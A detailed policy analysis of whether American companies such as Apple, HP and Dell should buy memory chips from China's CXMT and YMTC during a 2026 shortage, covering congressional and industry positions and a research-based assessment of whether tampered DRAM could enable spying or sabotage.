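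Apple has again proposed using Chinese memory only in products sold in China. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that Apple was negotiating with CXMT and YMTC, and that Cook had discussed the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Hess (2026), in *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle*, describes a broader plan, which Micron lobbied against, covering all devices sold outside the US. Reports in August again mention only products sold in China, so Apple's actual offer was probably limited to those.

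Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly rejected the idea on August 14. "The Trump administration is not in favor of that," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, adding that he had told Apple so "plainly". Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, answered that the company had "to look at all options". Khan also said Apple does not customize memory much, so it could largely avoid the export rules on sharing technical data with CXMT.

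Han (2026), in *Apple is only the test*, cites sources who thought Washington might reverse course and allow the purchases around a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi expected on September 24. But Evans (2026), in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory*, notes that one version of this rumour relied heavily on a single social media post. In September, TechSpot's *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (2026) still described Apple as exploring the option, and no approval appears to have become public by early December. Apple therefore seems to lack the assurance it wanted, but not to be legally barred from buying the chips. Even a promise from the Commerce Department would not have protected it fully, since Congress could still restrict imports.

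### ChinaTalk's argument

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published a more detailed case for buying in the spring of 2026. The article starts from the usual market argument that a fourth supplier would lower prices. It includes a calculation, which the author calls naive, that full access to CXMT could raise the supply of conventional DRAM by more than 25 percent. The calculation is naive because Chinese customers such as Xiaomi, Lenovo and Alibaba Cloud already buy everything CXMT makes, so American buyers would mostly be taking chips from them without adding to the world's supply.

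The author therefore puts more weight on bargaining power. A laptop maker that has qualified CXMT's chips can threaten to switch, even if it orders few, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron might then accept lower margins and return to fixed-price contracts. The author says the three companies had been moving to agreements that let them adjust the price after delivery.

The CSIS report estimates that CXMT's presence could reduce coming price increases by 5 to 15 percent, but does not show how the figure was calculated. If the reduction is proportional, a 20 percent rise would become 17 to 19 percent, a difference that would hardly be noticeable in the price of a laptop. If it is in percentage points, the same rise would be only 5 to 15 percent.

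Buyers' statements since then count against the bargaining argument. An executive at one PC company told the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei Asia*, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment," for fear of upsetting the three established makers, according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*. A buyer afraid to let its suppliers see it using CXMT can't gain much by threatening to leave them. The threat might work better once the established makers have spare chips and need customers again, but by then prices would probably be falling anyway.

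CXMT plans to use its large new Shanghai plant mainly for conventional DRAM, while Samsung has intended its P4 and P5 expansions for HBM, and SK Hynix and Micron have similar plans. CXMT also said at its stock market listing that most of its planned investment would go to wafer lines and better DRAM processes rather than HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory*.

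The author expects CXMT to be useful until about 2028, when SK Hynix's Yongin complex and Micron's plants in Boise and in Tongluo, Taiwan, should relieve the shortage. The memory market also tends to swing from shortage to glut, so customers may have little interest in CXMT by then. The established makers could relieve the shortage sooner by moving production from HBM back to conventional DRAM. They would only have to change the masks that print the circuit patterns, but the expensive machines that stack HBM would then stand idle. The author admits that nobody knows how they will divide their capacity between the two. If they did switch, American companies would have less reason to buy from CXMT and less risk of becoming dependent on it.

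#### The security argument for buying

The author also argues that American orders could slow China's progress in AI. CXMT was expected to devote 20 percent of its capacity to HBM in 2026, and might cut that to 15 percent if foreign customers made conventional DRAM more attractive. The author estimates CXMT's capacity at 300,000 wafers a month, so the cut would move 15,000 wafers a month away from AI memory. HBM is more profitable than conventional DRAM only when about 60 percent of the stacks have working vertical connections. CXMT was not expected to pass 40 percent before the end of 2026, though the author warns that this figure comes from industry rumour.

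According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by November. That doesn't show that foreign demand would make a difference. CXMT's conventional DRAM is already very profitable and sells almost entirely in China, so the company has a strong commercial reason to favour those chips even without American customers. If it pursues HBM regardless, that is probably because the Chinese government and Chinese AI companies want it to, and orders from Apple or Dell would not change that.

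A related argument is that every chip an American company buys is one that a Chinese company can't use. The chipmaker SMIC has said its orders are lagging because customers who can't get memory don't order the processors to go with it. The author suggests that American purchases would make this worse and leave SMIC less money for advanced chips. For that to happen, American companies would have to buy a lot of memory, whereas the author's bargaining argument assumes they would buy very little.

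#### The conditions

"Banning CXMT is the least defensible policy position right now," the author writes, but the article doesn't call for permanent, unlimited access. It suggests several ways to control the risk:

- Allow purchases during the shortage, then "slam the door" afterwards.
- Put higher tariffs on Chinese memory.
- Limit the share of its memory that a customer may buy from CXMT.
- Allow companies to qualify CXMT only for products sold in China.

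The article is inconsistent about using Chinese memory only in products for the Chinese market. Its introduction recommends this, and it later calls limited access "perhaps the best means" of balancing benefits and risks, but it then ranks China-only use below the other options. The article clearly opposes a ban, but it supports China-only use less strongly than its introduction suggests.

The author sees another advantage in closing the market later, which is that CXMT might be left with debts and underused factories after expanding for American customers, but concedes that CXMT is unlikely to be so naive. The plan would also be a problem for American companies. Apple wanted an assurance against such a change of policy, and a government that intended to shut CXMT out in 2028 could not honestly give one.

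### What companies have done so far

Several companies have tested CXMT's chips, but far fewer sell products that contain them. HP began qualifying the chips in February 2026 and planned to watch the market until mid-year before deciding whether to use them outside the US, according to Taiwan News. Dell was testing them as a precaution, without committing to buy. Acer and Asus instead asked their Chinese manufacturing partners to find Chinese-made memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading PC manufacturers considering using Chinese memory chips*.

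Unnamed sources told *Nikkei Asia* that by early August HP, Asus and Acer had finished qualifying the chips and were shipping them in a handful of notebook models, none sold in the United States. HP declined to comment, Asus did not respond, and Acer said only that it worked with multiple suppliers. A week later, Akhter still listed HP among the companies evaluating CXMT, alongside Apple and Dell. Both accounts could be true if HP was selling a few models with the chips while testing them for others.

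In August, Apple was testing CXMT's chips across its product lines, including iPhones and MacBooks, according to Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026), and its talks with the company were at an early stage. CXMT has also supplied DDR5 to Corsair, which sells memory modules. The motherboard maker Gigabyte has announced support for CXMT's memory, which means that customers can use the chips with its boards, not that Gigabyte buys them.

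| Company | Testing and qualification | Shipping | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP, Asus, Acer | Qualified around mid-2026 | Small volumes, in a few notebook models outside the US | August 2026 |
| Dell | Still evaluating | None reported | August 2026 |
| Apple | Testing in iPhones and MacBooks | None reported | September 2026 |
| Corsair | Not described | CXMT has supplied it with DDR5 | June 2026 |
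| Gigabyte | Supports CXMT memory on its motherboards | Not applicable | August 2026 |

No larger commitment by any of these companies appears to have become public by early December. CXMT's foreign business was also very small to begin with, since only 3 percent of its 2025 revenue came from outside China and Hong Kong.

These companies are not getting cheap memory. In June, The Next Web wrote that CXMT was undercutting the established makers in its sales to Corsair and other Western brands. But by August, one of *Nikkei Asia*'s sources said CXMT's DRAM was "definitely no cheaper" than Samsung's. MacRumors' *Apple Testing Chinese Memory Chips in iPhones and MacBooks* (2026) reported that CXMT's prices matched those of the three established makers and were sometimes higher. CXMT had recently raised prices for existing customers, which may explain the difference. Buyers also couldn't reserve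 its chips beyond the current quarter.

CXMT could afford to charge less, because production costs are only about a tenth of its revenue. Rolf Bulk, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, estimates that CXMT spends 20 to 30 percent more per bit than its rivals, according to *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026), a *Fortune* article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. But even these higher costs don't explain its prices.

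PC makers are therefore paying for a backup supplier. HP, Asus and Acer have already qualified the chips for at least a few models, and could order more quickly if CXMT had chips to spare or the US government became more welcoming. Having a backup is a modest benefit, but it doesn't depend on CXMT's chips being cheap today.

### Does China-only use answer the objections?

China-only use would keep Chinese memory out of most American devices and would probably help Apple. Evans expects it to help Apple meet demand but not to lower Apple's prices. American buyers as a group would benefit less. If CXMT sold Apple chips that it would otherwise have sold to Xiaomi, Xiaomi would have to look elsewhere and might bid for the Korean chips that Apple no longer needed. Buyers outside China would gain only if CXMT expanded its output or its Chinese customers didn't replace the chips they lost.

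Seven senators from both parties rejected the compromise in a July letter to Cook. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips* gives the full text. The senators argue that the restriction won't last, because once a chip has passed Apple's tests, using it worldwide is "a single procurement decision away". They add that CXMT would gain revenue and prestige wherever Apple sold the phones, and that other buyers would follow Apple's lead.

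The work involved may be greater than the first objection implies. Because Apple can't easily order custom chips from CXMT, it might have to redesign parts of its Chinese models around standard ones, according to *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026). It would then have to redesign its other models before using the chips elsewhere. But Khan's remark that memory needs little customization suggests this obstacle could be small. The government could provide a stronger safeguard by making any assurance to Apple conditional on the chips staying in China.

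The second objection is harder to answer, because CXMT gets paid and gains Apple's endorsement even if Apple keeps its promise. The ChinaTalk article argues that the endorsement would add little. Chinese phone, PC and cloud companies have already qualified CXMT and push it to exceed the industry's minimum standards, so working with Apple would only "perhaps move the needle a bit". The article also argues that export controls on chipmaking machines hold CXMT back more than a lack of money does. The sales to HP, Asus and Acer support the point about endorsement, since CXMT can already point to well-known foreign customers.

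The money also matters less while CXMT can sell everything it makes. During the shortage, an order from Apple would mostly replace a Chinese customer's order, and would increase CXMT's revenue only if Apple paid more. Once the shortage ends, an order from Apple would bring in money CXMT might not get from anyone else.

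## The case against buying Chinese memory

Opponents of the purchases mainly fear that someone could tamper with the chips, that Beijing could cut off the supply once American companies relied on it, and that the orders could help a state-backed company drive its rivals out of business. Restricting the chips to use in China would address the fear of tampering better than the fear about competition.

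### Subsidized competition

Akhter bases his August article mainly on the competition argument. He concedes that companies would have a good case for buying the chips if security flaws were the only concern. But he thinks even a perfectly safe chip could do harm by helping CXMT become a global competitor in a business where survival depends on money.

Memory makers have to survive long periods of low prices. In 1995, ten companies held about 80 percent of the DRAM market, but Hitachi, IBM, NEC, Texas Instruments and others have since left it. Akhter expects CXMT to outlast its rivals in the next slump because the Chinese state will cover its losses. The city of Hefei funded CXMT at the start because private investors would not. CXMT still lost $1.2 billion in 2024, a year of rising memory prices. In a slump, it could keep selling below cost while Micron, which has committed about $200 billion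 to American production, had to cut back. Washington might then have to rescue Micron, perhaps repeatedly, and Akhter counts that as part of the cost of buying from CXMT.

Akhter's historical examples only partly support his argument. Qimonda of Germany went into liquidation despite several bailouts, and Elpida of Japan collapsed less than three years after receiving ¥30 billion of public money. Akhter mentions them to show that a rescue might not save Micron, but CXMT could also fail despite state support. His argument holds only if China is willing to lose far more than Germany or Japan was.

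Akhter argues that American orders matter mainly because they would improve CXMT's reputation. He quotes analysts at Citi, who wrote that Apple's interest was leading the market to see CXMT as a "credible global No. 4 DRAM maker" and no longer as a domestic substitute. He also expects such partnerships to speed up CXMT's work on HBM.

Akhter also points to Apple's history in China, where it was investing $55 billion a year in its supply chain by 2015. Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data and encryption keys to a state-owned operator in 2018. In 2024 it removed Western messaging apps from its Chinese app store the same day regulators ordered it to. He thinks buying CXMT's memory would start the same kind of dependence. The comparison is useful because it involves the same company and the same government, but memory is easier to replace than a network of assembly plants. Apple could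 return to Samsung or Micron for standard chips once they had enough to sell.

Since CXMT already sells all its output, most of the harm Akhter describes would come from Apple's endorsement and from orders that continued after the shortage. A firm time limit on purchases would prevent the later orders but not the endorsement.

Akhter is a data-centre regulatory lawyer at Microsoft and writes in a personal capacity. He acknowledges that Microsoft would benefit from cheaper memory and from the expansion of allied production that he recommends. Keeping CXMT out would not obviously help Microsoft in the short term, so his job there is not a strong reason to distrust his argument.

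Beijing generally responds to American restrictions by saying that they hurt Americans. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in July that protectionism harms US companies and consumers and does not make the US more competitive, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. overstretching concept of national security* (2026). Mao was answering a question about a ban on humanoid robots, not memory chips.

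### Supply cut-offs and tampering

In *The Trump Administration Strikes a Big Blow to China’s Chip Chain*, a June 2026 commentary from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Sobolik's most immediate concern is that China could cut off supply. China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan in 2010 during a territorial dispute, and has more recently restricted exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Sobolik warns that memory could be next, which would give Beijing power over American AI data centres.

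China had that power over rare earths because its customers had few other sources. CXMT has about 9 percent of DRAM revenue, and the American companies testing its chips want them for phones and laptops rather than AI data centres. A cut-off would hurt a company like HP only if it relied on CXMT for much of its memory. A cut-off would be much more dangerous if subsidized competition had already driven out Micron or one of the Korean makers, so this argument depends partly on Akhter's.

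Sobolik argues that a hostile government could manipulate updates to a memory chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, to steal data or sabotage equipment in a crisis. This risk doesn't depend on market share, since even one compromised chip could do harm in a sensitive system. He gives no example of anyone doing this with a memory chip, and he does not separate DRAM from flash storage, though the two may carry different risks.

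Sobolik is most concerned about chips in government systems and defence-linked infrastructure. Section 5949 will keep CXMT's chips out of most new federal equipment from December 2027, so a ban on consumer products would add less protection there. The ban could still help if consumer parts entered military supply chains, which some US officials worry could happen.

CXMT argues in its lawsuit that its chips are for civilian use. This defence addresses the charge that it is a military supplier but not the fear of tampering, because the Chinese government could pressure a purely civilian company too.

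Sobolik also makes the competition argument, comparing CXMT and YMTC with the telecoms company Huawei, which undercut its foreign rivals on price. He writes that by some measures the two companies charge 15 percent less than their competitors. But CXMT's discount had disappeared by August, and its prices are far above its production costs, so current prices do not show that it is trying to drive rivals out. They are little guide to what it would do in a slump.

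He wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, a pending bill on chipmaking machines. China's Commerce Ministry said in April that the act and related bills would seriously undermine the international economic and trade order, according to Xinhua's *China warns against US export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026).

### What members of Congress want

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides, a Democrat from California, put their demands to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in July. Akhter cites a letter of July 14, while the committee's web page is dated July 16. They are the same letter, which the committee posted two days after its date. House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) sets out three requests:

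- **Purchases:** forbid US companies to buy memory from CXMT, YMTC or any other firm on the Entity List or the 1260H list for use in AI systems, data centres, federal information technology or critical infrastructure.
- **Export controls:** tighten the existing restrictions on YMTC and speed up a formal review of whether to add CXMT to the Entity List.
- **Allied supply chains:** work with South Korea, Japan, the European Union and others to stop the two companies from using the shortage to win customers there.

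The purchasing ban proposed by Moolenaar and Whitesides doesn't cover ordinary phones, laptops or cars, although Shilov reported it as a general ban on buying from the listed companies. Apple could apparently still put CXMT's memory in an iPhone, even though Moolenaar and Whitesides clearly want to stop Apple, since they urge Lutnick not to authorize American purchases. The request about allies could affect consumer products more, because HP, Asus and Acer sell their few models with CXMT memory outside the United States.

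The two representatives also claim that every American purchase "will directly subsidize" the Chinese army's development of memory technology. The Pentagon's listing supports only a much weaker claim, since a company can be listed without having passed any money to the army. YMTC, which is also suing over its listing, says its products are for civilian use only. The Pentagon answers that it has "substantial" evidence because the products have military applications, according to Law360's *YANGTZE MEMORY TECHNOLOGIES COMPANY, LTD. v. U.S. DEPARTMENT OF DEFENSE et al* (2026). Many ordinary chips have military applications, so this does not show where a customer's money goes. Central News Agency's *Chinese Biotech Firm WuXi AppTec Sues Pentagon Over Military Company Designation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry condemned the Pentagon's June listings.

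Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the same House committee, also worries about dependence on China, but he faults the Trump administration rather than the companies. He wrote to Lutnick on July 22 that the administration had made the shortage worse by delaying CHIPS Act money for Samsung and SK Hynix. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he also asked whether Commerce plans to let companies buy from CXMT and how it would handle the risks. But the two subsidized projects he describes would make HBM and logic chips, so faster payments would have done little for buyers of conventional DRAM.

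A week later, the seven senators who rejected China-only use in their letter to Cook asked Apple to promise by August 21 not to use CXMT or YMTC memory in any product. They also asked whether Apple had requested priority from American or South Korean makers, according to Bloomberg's *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026). Apple was reportedly still exploring Chinese memory in September, so it had probably not made the promise.

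In November, Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology. Cotton wrote that the company "poses a growing risk to our economic prosperity and military superiority". CXMT did not immediately comment (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*).

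### Would an Entity List designation help?

Demands for trade curbs on CXMT predate the shortage. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House China committee, called for them in 2023 after Beijing restricted purchases of Micron's chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands action against Chinese chip firm CXMT after Micron*. Akhter writes that officials took CXMT off a draft of the Entity List in 2024, and that the company has since passed the interagency review that precedes a listing. Shepardson reports that the administration has also held off listing more than 100 other companies, and that Commerce has added nobody to the list since October 2025. CXMT's absence therefore probably reflects a general pause more than a judgement that the company is safe.

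Akhter wants a listing because it could deny CXMT the foreign machines and technology it needs to grow. The results of earlier listings varied widely. Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM company, stopped production within five months of its listing in 2018, but SMIC and YMTC are still in business. Akhter says the aim is to limit CXMT's growth and its access to Western customers, not to close it down.

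A listing could make the present shortage worse if it kept CXMT from maintaining its machines. CXMT's output would fall, its Chinese customers would compete for Korean and American chips, and prices would rise for everyone. Akhter argues that refusing to buy from CXMT involves no real trade-off between relief now and security later, because CXMT has no chips to spare. That argument is fair for a refusal to buy, but it doesn't apply to a listing that could reduce CXMT's existing output.

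China could also retaliate, as many people thought it did when it restricted Micron. Akhter answers that Beijing acts in its own interests and may do so whatever Washington decides. A listing would still give it another reason to act.

### The proposed investigation of CXMT

On July 28, the *New York Post* reported that at least half a dozen members of Congress from both parties planned to ask the administration for a formal national-security investigation of CXMT. The lawmakers suspected Beijing of arranging the company's stock market listing to support a military asset, according to *US lawmakers seek national security probe of Chinese chip giant CXMT* (Franey, 2026). CXMT's shares had risen 466 percent on their first day of trading. An unnamed senior official spoke of "a real suspicion" that the Communist Party had intervened.

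The rise in CXMT's share price is weak evidence of a hidden subsidy. The gains went to shareholders, while CXMT received only the offer price, about $8.6 billion in total. A government that wanted to give the company more money through the listing could have arranged for investors to pay a higher offer price.

Congressional leaders also reportedly asked for an urgent closed briefing, and lawmakers considered using the annual defence act to require the investigation. But they had not decided whether it would go ahead or what it would cover, according to *美의회, CXMT 국가안보 조사 추진* (황, 2026). It is unclear whether the administration opened an investigation. The senators' letter to Apple, which came a day after the *Post*'s story, was about Apple's purchases. The final defence act could still order an investigation.

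### What the memory makers want

The established memory makers have a financial reason to keep memory chips in short supply. Micron's shares rose 727 percent in twelve months, according to 9to5Mac, and its market value briefly passed those of Meta and Tesla in June, according to The Next Web's *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips*.

Their trade group, SEMI, wrote to four cabinet secretaries on July 1. The letter, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), makes the same argument against interfering with prices and capacity that CSIS attributed to the three makers. It does not mention China or CXMT, so it is not evidence that the group opposes Chinese memory. SEMI has more than 3,000 members, including Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chip sector group writes letter to treasury secretary Scott Bessent* (2026). SEMI also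 represents equipment makers, some of which probably sell to Chinese factories and would not want stricter rules.

SEMI does want some government help. It asks Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories beyond 2026 and to make more of the supply chain eligible, which would benefit its members. It also asks for the Food and Drug Administration to speed up approval of medical devices that use newer memory, which is easier to obtain. This would do more for buyers and would help manufacturers that gain little from China-only use.

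SEMI says its members are already expanding as fast as they can. It expects DRAM makers to spend $37 billion on equipment in 2026, 29 percent more than in 2025. That spending is less than a fifth of the industry's revenue in the third quarter alone. The figure excludes factory buildings, but the comparison gives some support to Apple's complaint that Micron is investing too slowly.

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, warned Lutnick that subsidized Chinese companies could do to American memory what they had done to American steel, regardless of where Apple sold its devices. Cult of Mac's *Micron fights to kill Apple’s Chinese memory chip plan*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Apple accused Micron of price gouging, with gross margins above 80 percent. Micron replied that Apple's hard bargaining in the past had discouraged it from building more capacity. If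 so, that would justify Apple signing longer contracts at prices better for Micron, but it wouldn't justify banning CXMT.

Four of the seven senators who wrote to Apple also have a local interest, because they represent New York, Indiana or Idaho, where Micron or SK Hynix is investing billions of dollars. Bloomberg notes that cheap Chinese memory could threaten those projects. The security argument also overlaps somewhat with Micron's lobbying, since Sobolik cites warnings from Micron officials when comparing memory with solar panels and batteries.

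Micron's interest does not make its argument about subsidies wrong, and Akhter reaches much the same conclusion without sharing that interest. The argument is weak at present, because Micron can sell everything it makes and would lose little if Apple bought some chips from CXMT. It is stronger for the years after about 2028, when the established makers may need customers again. The warnings about tampering and supply cut-offs do not depend on Micron's profits. SEMI's objection to price controls also holds regardless of who makes it, but it is irrelevant to whether Apple should buy from CXMT.

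## Whether a memory chip can be used for spying or sabotage

A tampered DRAM chip could not spy by itself, because it has no network connection and exchanges data only with its processor. An attacker would also need software on the same machine or physical access to it. Sabotage would be easier, since a failing chip does harm without sending data. Researchers have shown in simulations how both might work, but nobody appears to have publicly documented a tampered part from CXMT or YMTC.

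### What a DRAM chip can do

When a processor needs data from memory, it sends a request to the memory controller, a circuit that is usually built into the processor in modern computers. The controller identifies which chips hold the data and sends them a command. Each chip reads out a row of cells and returns the requested bits. A memory chip can't start an exchange or contact another device.

A DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge. Reading the cell drains the charge, so the chip must then write the bit back. The charge also leaks away, so the chip must refresh every row many times a second.

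According to a 2023 news report carried by AJOT, an American transport journal, memory chips are mostly basic grids of transistors that run no code, and hackers have rarely used them to break into systems. That description is slightly simplified, because DDR5 chips also contain circuits that correct some of their own errors. But a manufacturer can't send a DRAM chip new software after selling it.

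A solid-state drive is much closer to a small computer, because its controller has its own processor and runs firmware that the manufacturer can update. Malicious firmware could survive a restart and return an altered file the next time the computer starts. NCC Group, a security consultancy, points out that devices also store their own firmware in non-volatile memory. Sobolik's warning about firmware updates therefore applies far more to drives than to DRAM. The risk from a drive depends largely on who supplies the controller, since a device maker could combine YMTC's NAND flash with another company's controller and firmware.

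### Reading data out

Passwords and encryption keys pass through DRAM whenever a program uses them, so a tampered chip could copy them. Getting the copy to the attacker is the hard part. *TrappeD* (Nagarajan, De and colleagues, 2020) describes one method, simulated at Pennsylvania State University, in which a hidden circuit in the memory copies data from an address the attacker can't read to one the attacker can. The attacker's software switches the circuit on by accessing a particular address 1,837 times, then reads the copy.

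The demonstration was easier than a real attack would be. The attacker's software and the secret were part of the same program. The circuit that counted the accesses was also in the processor's cache rather than the DRAM, so a memory maker such as CXMT could not have built that version alone.

The main defence is encryption. Some processors encrypt data before sending it to memory, so the chip holds only scrambled bits. Designers of these systems usually treat everything outside the processor, including the memory, as untrusted, according to *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025). Encryption also protects against a thief who reads the DRAM just after the power goes off, before its contents have faded. Many servers offer memory encryption, but many consumer devices don't.

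Several attacks have shown that encryption does not always protect memory. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built a small circuit board that fits between the processor and memory and costs less than 50 euros. In 2025 they used it to get past Intel's and AMD's memory protection for servers. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a similar attack, TEE.fail, which works on newer machines with DDR5 memory but also requires the attacker to take over the core of the operating system.

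These attacks require someone to get physical access to the server and insert the device. A hostile memory maker would not need that access because its hardware would already be installed. It would still need software on the machine or an accomplice nearby.

A memory module, the small board that plugs into a PC or server, carries a configuration chip alongside its DRAM chips, and this chip can also be a danger. The BadRAM attack altered it so that two addresses led to the same place in memory (heise online, *BadRAM*). The attack cost about $10 and required access to the module only once (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025, *BadRAM*). A buyer could reduce this risk by buying bare chips from CXMT and having a trusted company assemble the modules.

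Intel's countermeasure uses the spare bits that server memory has for error correction. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) describes how one of these bits marks data from the protected area. If the processor finds the wrong mark, it treats this as an attack and disables the protection feature. But the mark is stored in DRAM, so a chip designed to forge the mark might pass the check.

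Stronger cryptographic checks exist, but De Meulemeester and Wilke say that Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned them. One likely reason is that the checks take up memory that few buyers would give up at 2026 prices. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) put the extra storage at more than 20 percent, on top of additional memory traffic.

### Corrupting data

Changing data can be as useful to an attacker as reading it. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a chip that forces a message to all zeros just before the processor encrypts it. The encrypted output could then reveal the key.

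Error correction makes it much harder for a tampered chip to alter data undetected. Server memory stores check bits alongside the data, and the processor uses them to repair one or two wrong bits and detect many larger errors. A tampered chip could still crash the machine, but it could return false data undetected only if it changed the check bits to match. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest keeping the check bits in a separate memory, small enough for engineers to test thoroughly. The error correction inside DDR5 chips does not protect against tampering by the chips' manufacturer.

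Encryption also helps against tampering, because someone who alters encrypted data can't choose what it will become when the processor decrypts it. But random errors can still be useful to an attacker. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* includes a proof-of-concept attack on GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, while it was producing digital signatures.

Attackers can also corrupt data in memory chips that nobody has tampered with. In a Rowhammer attack, software accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. According to Tom's Hardware, ETH Zürich and Google demonstrated a version called Phoenix in 2025 on 15 DDR5 modules from SK Hynix. Phoenix could give an attacker control of the computer despite error correction, although the researchers tested only one AMD platform. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM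 ecosystem* says current DDR5 systems lack a robust defence. *Quantifying Memory Cells Vulnerability for DRAM Security* (2026) lists related attacks, including RAMBleed, which uses bit flips to work out secret data.

An attacker who already has software on a machine may not need a tampered chip, regardless of who made the memory. But DRAM chips contain part of the defence against Rowhammer, and a hostile manufacturer could leave that part weak on purpose. This would be hard to prove, because the weakness would look like an ordinary flaw and there would be no suspicious circuit for inspectors to find.

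### Failing on command

Making a memory chip fail is easier for an attacker than stealing or falsifying data, because no data has to leave the device and no false data has to pass as real. Nagarajan and colleagues simulated a circuit that makes memory cells lose their charge early. In the stronger of two settings, 43.6 percent of the simulated cells lost their data within five milliseconds, well short of the usual time between refreshes.

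The attacker still needs a way to trigger the failure at the right moment, such as software on the device or perhaps particular data sent to it. A manufacturer could instead make chips fail after a certain amount of use, without any signal, but it would have little control over when they failed or whom the failures hurt.

Encryption can't prevent an attack that makes many chips fail at once, and error correction can't repair the damage. Spare machines with memory from another supplier would keep a service running. The attack would also be very expensive for the manufacturer, because investigators could probably trace the identical failures to it, and it would then lose its foreign customers. That risk is a strong deterrent in peacetime but a much weaker one in a war, when the manufacturer might lose those customers anyway.

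### Whether inspection would find a tampered chip

Engineers call a hidden malicious circuit a hardware Trojan. The trigger that Nagarajan and colleagues designed would cover about 43 square micrometres, or roughly one part in 1.9 million of a typical memory chip, not counting the circuits that copy or corrupt data. They argue that factory tests would miss it because no such test would access one address enough times to activate it. This conclusion rests on simulation, since nobody manufactured the chip. Nagarajan and colleagues also doubt that some earlier designs would work in practice, because those designs needed connections to individual memory cells, which manufacturers pack very tightly.

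Researchers have studied Trojans in logic chips, such as processors, more thoroughly than those in memory chips. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), altering 20 of a circuit's standard building blocks, or cells, increased the area of a small design by 3.6 percent but that of a large one by only 0.05 percent. Looking for added area is therefore a poor way to detect a Trojan in a large chip.

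Inspection with a microscope works better, at least when inspectors know what the chip should look like. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test on four logic chips. The researchers made small changes to the design files, photographed the real chips with an electron microscope and used an algorithm to find differences between the files and the photographs. It found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features. Endres Puschner, who led the work with Steffen Becker, said the findings gave cause for "cautious optimism".

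Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images with a better method and caught every planted change. But they found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look the same from the back of the chip. They designed a backdoor for a small processor by swapping such cells, and the images would not reveal it. They recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid these cells, which works only if the designer is honest.

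These methods would be difficult to use on CXMT's memory. CXMT designs and manufactures its own chips, so an American buyer has no independent design to compare them with. The buyer could compare chips from different batches and perhaps notice a later change, but a Trojan present from the start would look normal. The inspection also destroys the chip and takes hours of skilled work, so it can cover only a few samples. Dorschel and colleagues write that no practical defence exists against a factory that can alter anything.

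Ordinary qualification provides even less assurance. It establishes that a chip is reliable and works with the rest of the device, so the approvals by HP, Asus and Acer are weak evidence that a chip has no hidden functions. CXMT's argument that its products follow the industry standard is also weak, because a standard specifies how a chip must respond to the controller, not what other circuits it may contain.

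### No documented case

No one appears to have publicly reported a tampered CXMT or YMTC part. Neither Sobolik's commentary nor the lawmakers' published objections give an example. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a 2018 Bloomberg story about Chinese tampering as one of the motives for their work, but the story was about server motherboards, and the companies it named as victims denied it.

The lack of a known case is evidence against the claim that CXMT's present chips are known to be compromised, but it is much weaker evidence that they are safe. Until 2026 CXMT sold very little outside China, so few Western laboratories had a reason to examine its chips, and a government that found a compromised chip might keep the discovery secret. A manufacturer could also supply clean chips for qualification and change the design later.

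Experts disagree about how seriously to take an attack that nobody has seen. Becker warned that Trojans could, in extreme cases, let an attacker "paralyse parts of the telecommunications infrastructure at the push of a button", although he was talking about chips in general. Sobolik takes a similar view of Chinese memory. Akhter doesn't think security flaws alone would justify refusing CXMT's chips. Akhter's argument is stronger when the DRAM is in ordinary consumer devices, because an attacker would need much more than the chip, but Becker's warning deserves more weight where a single failure could do great damage.

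### China's restriction on Micron

China restricted purchases from the American memory maker Micron on security grounds in 2023, without publishing technical evidence. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced a review of Micron's products on March 31. Seven weeks later, it reported "relatively serious" risks and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. It did not specify the risks or the products, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*.

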